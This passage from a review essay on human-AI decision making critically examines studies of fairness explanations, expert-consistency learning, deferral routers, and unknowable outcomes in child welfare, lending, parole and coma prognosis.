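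The link between fairness perceptions and overrides is an association. The researchers asked about fairness last so that the questions would not influence decisions, but this means the decisions could have influenced the answers. Someone who has just rejected half of a system's advice may rate it as unfair to justify having done so. Random assignment shows that the choice of highlighted words changed both perceptions and overrides, but not that the perceptions caused the overrides, which the workshop paper's chain of effects requires.

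Distrust of the gendered model was also more reasonable than the 14 cases suggest. The gendered model was the weaker of the two across the wider set of biographies, and participants could not know that the researchers had chosen cases on which the models agreed. Guo and colleagues distinguish a poor decision from an unlucky one, and by that distinction a person may sensibly override a model that seems to judge professors by their pronouns and still be wrong about a particular professor.

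### Why a model's use of gender is a poor guide

Deck and colleagues explain why ignoring gender is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to produce fair outcomes. People who override a model because it uses gender assume that ignoring it would make the model fair.

Removing explicit gender indicators is not enough to eliminate gender gaps because other information can reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the BIOS biographies and retrained their models. The gender gaps shrank but did not disappear, and they still correlated with women's share of each occupation. For the simplest model, the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. The researchers compare this with orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

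A model also doesn't have to exclude gender or race to be fair, because the same information can mean different things for different groups. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admission tests. Wealthier students can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may not predict the same success at college for everyone. A model that uses applicants' group membership can account for this, while one without that information will underrate some applicants. A model that uses gender or race can therefore have smaller error gaps between groups than one that does not.

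Some people object to a model's use of gender whatever its results. Their objection is about fair procedure, so an error gap cannot settle it. Feature-based explanations are also weak evidence of whether a model uses gender. Deck and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered models so that sensitive features appeared unimportant in the explanations while the outcomes became less fair. A company could make a biased model look acceptable in the same way, and people who judged it by its highlighted words would override it less.

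### Explanations in loan decisions

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with loans in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from logistic regression models that the researchers had trained to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

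The researchers measured fairness by demographic parity, here the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. The AI alone scored about 0.67, where 1 means equal rates. When the model used gender openly, explanations helped people notice the bias, but people who saw them accepted fewer women than those who did not, so parity fell. When the model used university, explanations did not help people notice the bias, and parity also fell. Accuracy rose in both cases, but this may partly reflect the data, because the researchers had assigned gender so that women were more likely to repay late.

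Halfway through the study, the researchers told participants that the model accepted women at a much lower rate than men. They also told some participants which universities were associated with women. With the proxy model, people who had both explanations and this disclosure then accepted more women. Parity rose, but it was not significantly better than among people who had received neither. The disclosure seems to have undone harm that the explanations had caused.

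This appears to contradict the biography experiment, in which pointing to gender narrowed the gap, but one study compared error rates and the other acceptance rates. The explanations also differed. The gendered biography model could use only gender-related words, so a sceptical participant had little other reason to trust it. In the loan charts, gender was one bar among several, and some participants weighed the positive bars against the negative ones, including the bar for gender. That could explain why they noticed the bias and followed it anyway, but neither study tested this.

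### A study in favour of fairness explanations

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Forty-eight people without relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole in three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was overall, which ethnic group it disadvantaged, and how much each feature contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated the advice and the charts, making the advice right exactly half the time. The charts contained no information about which recommendations were wrong.

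Accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions. The average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. For men and women, the difference was 24.5, 17.2 and 11.0 points. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, mainly compared with unaided decisions.

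The number of decisions offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and the researchers recorded the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. Even an unbiased person will show some gap by luck, and luck matters more when there are fewer decisions. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time for both groups, the average gap from luck is roughly

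0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n),

where n is the number of decisions per group. With 4, 8 and 16 decisions per group, this gives about 28, 20 and 14 points. Participants with no bias at all would have produced nearly the same decline. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but these figures suggest otherwise. The study is weak evidence that fairness explanations work, and a version with equal numbers of decisions could settle the matter.

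The parole study's result, even if it held up, would not contradict the biography experiment, because the two gave people different information. Word highlighting shows what influenced one recommendation, whereas the parole chart showed which group the AI tended to treat unfairly. Knowing which group is treated unfairly can help people decide which way to lean when they are unsure, although it does not identify individual errors. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers information about a system's fairness towards different groups. The disclosures in the loan experiment are the closest test of that suggestion so far, and people given both disclosures and explanations decided no more fairly than people given neither.

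## Algorithms that learn from experts or leave cases to them

Prompts and explanations are meant to help people use a model better without changing the model. A designer can instead train the model on experts' past decisions, or add an algorithm that assigns each case to the model or a person. De-Arteaga developed a method for learning from experts with Vincent Jeanselme, Artur Dubrawski and Alexandra Chouldechova, and a method for assigning cases with Ruijiang Gao, Maytal Saar-Tsechansky and others. Both methods depend on records of past decisions, which have gaps that more records of the same kind will not fill.

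### The construct gap and selective labels

Child maltreatment hotlines are meant to identify children at risk of harm, but nobody records that risk directly, so Allegheny County's tool predicts placement outside the home instead. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) calls the mismatch between risk and placement a construct gap. Suppose parents leave a toddler alone overnight, an investigator visits, and the parents accept help and keep the child. The visit was justified, but because the child wasn't placed outside the home, a model trained on placements learns to give similar reports a low score.

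Other outcomes are missing altogether. The county learns what an investigation would reveal only if a worker screens the report in, just as a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A common correction gives extra weight to known outcomes from kinds of reports that workers rarely investigated. If workers investigated one in ten reports of a certain kind, each of those counts ten times. This works only if workers investigated some reports of every kind (a condition called positivity), since otherwise there are no known outcomes to weight, and if they chose which reports to investigate using only recorded information.

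### Learning from experts where they are consistent

The method developed by De-Arteaga and colleagues uses experts' decisions as training labels, but only where the experts appear to agree with one another. Agreement is hard to observe because usually only one worker assesses each report. The method estimates it in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded data.
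2. Find the cases where it predicts a decision with high certainty.
3. Check that the decisions of many experts, and not just one, drive each of those predictions.
4. Train the final model on the expert's decision where a case passes both tests, and on the observed outcome elsewhere.

The third step uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training case counted slightly more. For a training case i and a new case x,

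influence of i on x ≈ −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

f(x) is the prediction for x, L(i) is the model's error on case i, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights. The last two terms give the shift in the weights, and the first converts that shift into a change in the prediction. An expert's influence is the sum of the influences of the cases they handled. Experts count as consistent if the influence is spread over many of them and mostly moves the prediction in the same direction.

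Imagine a hotline with five workers. The table shows four reports, and for each of them the workers' influence pulls in one direction.

| Report | Predicted chance of screening in | Largest share of influence from one worker | Observed outcome | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler alone overnight | 97% | 24% | no placement | 1, from experts |
| Missed school in one district | 96% | 90% | no placement | 0, from outcome |
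| Untidy home | 60% | 25% | placement | 1, from outcome |
| Teenager playing loud music | 2% | 23% | unknown | 0, from experts |

The expert label corrects the toddler's case, which the placement record would have marked as low risk. The report about missed school looks just as certain, but one worker handles nearly all the reports from that district and always screens them in, so the certainty reflects that worker's habit. The loud-music report has no outcome because workers screened it out, but the expert label still lets the model learn from it, which addresses the lack of positivity.

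*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* tests the method in simulations of a clinical setting and on real child welfare data. It reports better predictive performance than learning from either observed outcomes or expert decisions alone. This is evidence that experts' decisions contain information missing from recorded outcomes, but weaker evidence that the model would protect more children, because a test on historical records has to use outcomes that the agency itself recorded.

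### When consistent experts are wrong

The method treats consistent experts as correct. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) offer some support for this in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. They grouped human decisions by predictability and compared them with reference answers. When people judged whether Twitter posts were offensive, the average reward was 0.478 out of a possible 0.5 for the 463 most predictable cases and 0.038 for the 132 least predictable. When people identified objects in photographs, the average for the most predictable cases was 0.9995 out of 1.

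But the reference answers for the posts also came from people, who had agreed unanimously on only 26 percent of the posts labelled as hate speech. If both groups shared a prejudice, answers that reflected it would be scored as correct. The photographs have more reliable reference answers, but prejudice is unlikely to affect whether someone recognises a frog or a truck.

Shared bias produces consistency just as shared knowledge does. If every worker at a hotline treats poverty as neglect, the model will predict their decisions with certainty, and each worker will have about the same influence on its predictions. The check on influence therefore protects against one eccentric worker, but not against an error that all the workers make. Selective labels make such an error hard to discover, because when workers consistently screen out children who need help, the method labels those children as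 low risk, and no investigation follows that could prove the label wrong.

Designers can look for shared bias by checking demographic parity, the comparison of rates used in the loan experiment. For example, if a model trained on outcomes flags 20 percent of both Black and white children, and adding expert labels raises the rate for Black children to 30 percent, the designer should ask whether the workers share a bias.

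Designers can't tell from the gap alone whether the experts were right. Workers may be prejudiced, or placement records may have missed more of the risk to Black children. Equal rates aren't conclusive either, since need may differ between groups. A bias may also affect a group that the data do not identify, such as families with a disabled parent. Designers can use the comparison to choose where to investigate, but they also need other evidence, such as an independent review of the cases.

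Gao and colleagues also simulated experts whose consistent decisions were sometimes wrong. Even when half of those decisions were wrong, using them improved the results of a human-AI team, although the total reward fell from about 1,720 to 608. The simulated errors were scattered at random, but a prejudice shared by experts would concentrate errors on particular people, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method is safe in that case.

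### Sending each case to a person or a model

In deferral, an algorithm called a router sends each case to either a person or a model, and whichever receives the case decides it alone. This avoids automation bias and algorithm aversion, because the person never sees a recommendation from the model to rely on or override. Deferral is possible only where the law and the institution allow a model to decide some cases alone. Gao and colleagues give content moderation, pricing and small loans as examples.

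Earlier deferral methods assumed that every past case came with a correct answer. In pricing, the company knows only how a customer responded to the price it offered. Gao and colleagues therefore train the router and the model to maximise an estimate of total reward:

total reward = Σ [d × (r − C) + (1 − d) × (π / π₀) × r]

The sum runs over past cases. For each case, r is the reward that followed the person's action, C is the cost of the person's time, and d is the probability that the router would send the case to a person. π is the probability that the model would have taken the same action, and π₀ is the probability with which people took it in similar cases.

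The ratio π / π₀ makes it possible to evaluate the model using decisions it did not make. Suppose staff offered a discount to one in four customers of a certain kind. Each recorded discount gets a weight of zero if the model would never offer it and a weight of four if the model would always offer it, because the record then also represents the three customers who got no offer.

The researchers tried two ways of training. In the two-stage version, they trained the model on all the cases and then trained a router to suit it. In the joint version, they trained both together, so that a model too simple to do well on every case could give up accuracy on the cases that people handle well and do better on the rest.

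### How well deferral works

One test used passages from biomedical journals that five crowd workers had classified. The algorithm was a small neural network. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the researchers varied the amount deducted for asking a person. One router chose only between the algorithm and the workers as a group, while a personalised router also chose which worker to ask. Both routers were trained jointly with the algorithm.

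| Charge per human decision | Annotators alone | Algorithm alone | Router | Personalised router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

The ordinary router beat both the annotators and the algorithm only when the charge was 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.05, it led the annotators by 2.2, less than the margin of 4.2 on the annotators' own score. Gao and colleagues say they chose 0.05 for their main comparison because it produces complementarity. The table therefore shows that the router can exploit complementarity when it exists, but doesn't measure how common it is.

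The personalised router did much better, and it learned to send nothing to the weakest annotator, who was right only 64 percent of the time. But "annotators alone" means asking one of the five at random. The charges imply 300 test cases, so the best annotator, who was right 93 percent of the time, would have scored about 279 alone with no charge, compared with the personalised router's 270.4. By the same calculation, the best annotator would also have scored higher at charges of 0.05 and 0.1. The personalised router therefore did not achieve complementary performance against the best person available, although an organisation may be unable to give all its work to one person.

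Deferral did better on a second set of real annotations, from 18 workers. People scored 53.8, the algorithm 66.5 and the jointly trained team 79.2. In a further test on the same data, the benefit shrank as the algorithm improved. Joint training added 10.8 points to a very small neural network and 8.7 to a larger one. Both networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiment does not show how much a person would add to a modern system.

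A router can also fail when new cases differ from its training data. In one test, the researchers trained the system on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits photographed in the street. The router could send each digit to the algorithm or to simulated people. The simulated people alone scored about 43,100 and the algorithm alone about 6,100. The router kept sending cases to the algorithm, and the combined system scored about 19,900. When the researchers added a detector for unfamiliar cases, the system sent every case to the simulated people and matched their score.

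### Information that people used but the data omit

The reward estimate is reliable only if no unrecorded information affected both the person's decision and its result. This assumption, called ignorability, is hard to meet in research on complementarity, because one of the main reasons to involve people is that they can use information missing from the data. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, for example, participants used features that the model lacked.

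A small example shows what can go wrong. A clerk serves 100 customers who look identical in the data. Fifty sound hesitant and will buy only with a discount, and the other 50 will pay full price. The clerk hears the difference, offers discounts only to the hesitant customers, and gets the best result every time, for a total reward of 100.

The method overestimates the reward of a model that offers everyone a discount, because it credits the model with successes that depended on what the clerk heard. The records show 50 discounts, all successful. The clerk offered a discount to half of these apparently identical customers, so the method counts each success twice and estimates the model's reward at 100. The model's true reward is 50, because it wastes discounts on the 50 customers who would have paid full price. If the clerk's time costs 0.05 per customer, the clerk's net reward is 95. The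 router therefore replaces the clerk with the model, and the reward falls by almost half.

Gao and colleagues state the assumption and argue that it is reasonable where the organisation records everything its staff used. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a deferral method for cases where it does not. The method replaces the single estimate of how likely people were to take each past action with a range of possible values, and trains the system to perform well across that range. In the clerk's case, the estimate is one half, while the true probability was 1 for hesitant customers and 0 for the others. A wide enough range would make the router less likely to rely on the model's apparent success. Choosing the width is difficult because no one can tell from the records how much the clerk learned from unrecorded information.

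The expert consistency method fails more safely when workers use information the model lacks. If they act on a caller's tone of voice, a model trained only on administrative records can't predict their decisions confidently. Those cases fail the certainty test, so the method uses the observed outcome instead. It learns little from what workers heard, but it doesn't assume the model has that information.

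### Outcomes that nobody can know

Many patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma. When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients at one American hospital. They knew the true outcome for the 1,026 who recovered or died despite full treatment, but not for the 1,650 whose life support was withdrawn. The researchers call a missing outcome label indeterminate when every way of filling it in rests on arbitrary choices or on assumptions that nobody can verify.

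To fill in the missing outcomes, the researchers could use estimates from an international panel of 38 specialists, who had reviewed the records of many of these patients and judged each one's chance of recovery with continued treatment. For 1,428 patients, three specialists had each given an estimate. The researchers trained ten random forests, a standard type of predictive model, which differed only in how they handled the missing outcomes.

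The table compares the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not. It also shows the number of patients in the withdrawn group whose chance of recovery each model put at 1 percent or less. Doctors often use this threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment.

| Treatment of the missing outcomes | AUC, known outcomes | At most 1% chance, unknown outcomes |
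|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and reweight the others | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use each specialist's rating separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Average the ratings | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most hopeful rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use ratings only where specialists agree | 0.926 | 10.9% |
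| Use ratings only where all see at most a 1% chance | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The models are almost indistinguishable on patients with known outcomes, but among patients whose outcomes are unknown, the share below the threshold ranges from 0.6 to 52 percent depending on the model. For 323 patients, 19.6 percent of the withdrawn group, one model predicted at most a 1 percent chance of recovery while another predicted more than 10 percent. Recalibration would not resolve this, because the models also rank patients differently. For one patient, the model trained on the most hopeful ratings predicted a chance of over 70 percent, while the model that copied similar patients predicted under 5 percent. For another patient, the two models' positions were reversed.

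Small decisions about how to code the ratings contribute to the spread. The researchers converted each rating to the top of its range, so a "very small chance", meaning 1 to 5 percent, became 5 percent. If one specialist gives that rating and two see no chance, the average is 1.7 percent, which is above the threshold.

Some of the ten methods are easier to defend than others. Assuming that every withdrawal was correct defeats the purpose of a tool meant to improve those decisions, and the panel often saw some potential for recovery. Reweighting relies on positivity, which fails here because doctors almost never continue treatment for patients with certain signs. But the results still vary widely without the weakest methods. The methods in the last three rows all rely on agreement among experts, the idea behind De-Arteaga's earlier method, and their results range from 10.9 to 43.9 percent.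 Schoeffer and colleagues now say it is impossible to verify the assumption that experts are right when they agree.

These missing outcomes also make it hard to measure appropriate reliance, which requires knowing which recommendations were correct. If a model predicts no recovery, the doctor continues treatment anyway, and the patient wakes, the doctor made a corrective override. If the doctor instead accepts the prediction and ends treatment, the patient's death seems to confirm it, but the patient would have died even if the prediction was wrong. Researchers also cannot classify an override in which the doctor rejects a hopeful prediction and ends treatment. They can therefore score only decisions to continue treatment, which do not show how often the same doctor ended treatment too soon.

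Schoeffer and colleagues leave open how to define appropriate reliance in such cases. For now, they recommend testing models on cases with known outcomes and reporting how much the predictions of differently trained models vary on the other cases. They also suggest building tools that predict something that can be checked, such as how specialists judged similar patients. Researchers could then verify whether the tool described the specialists' views correctly, but not whether a doctor who disagreed with them was right about the patient.
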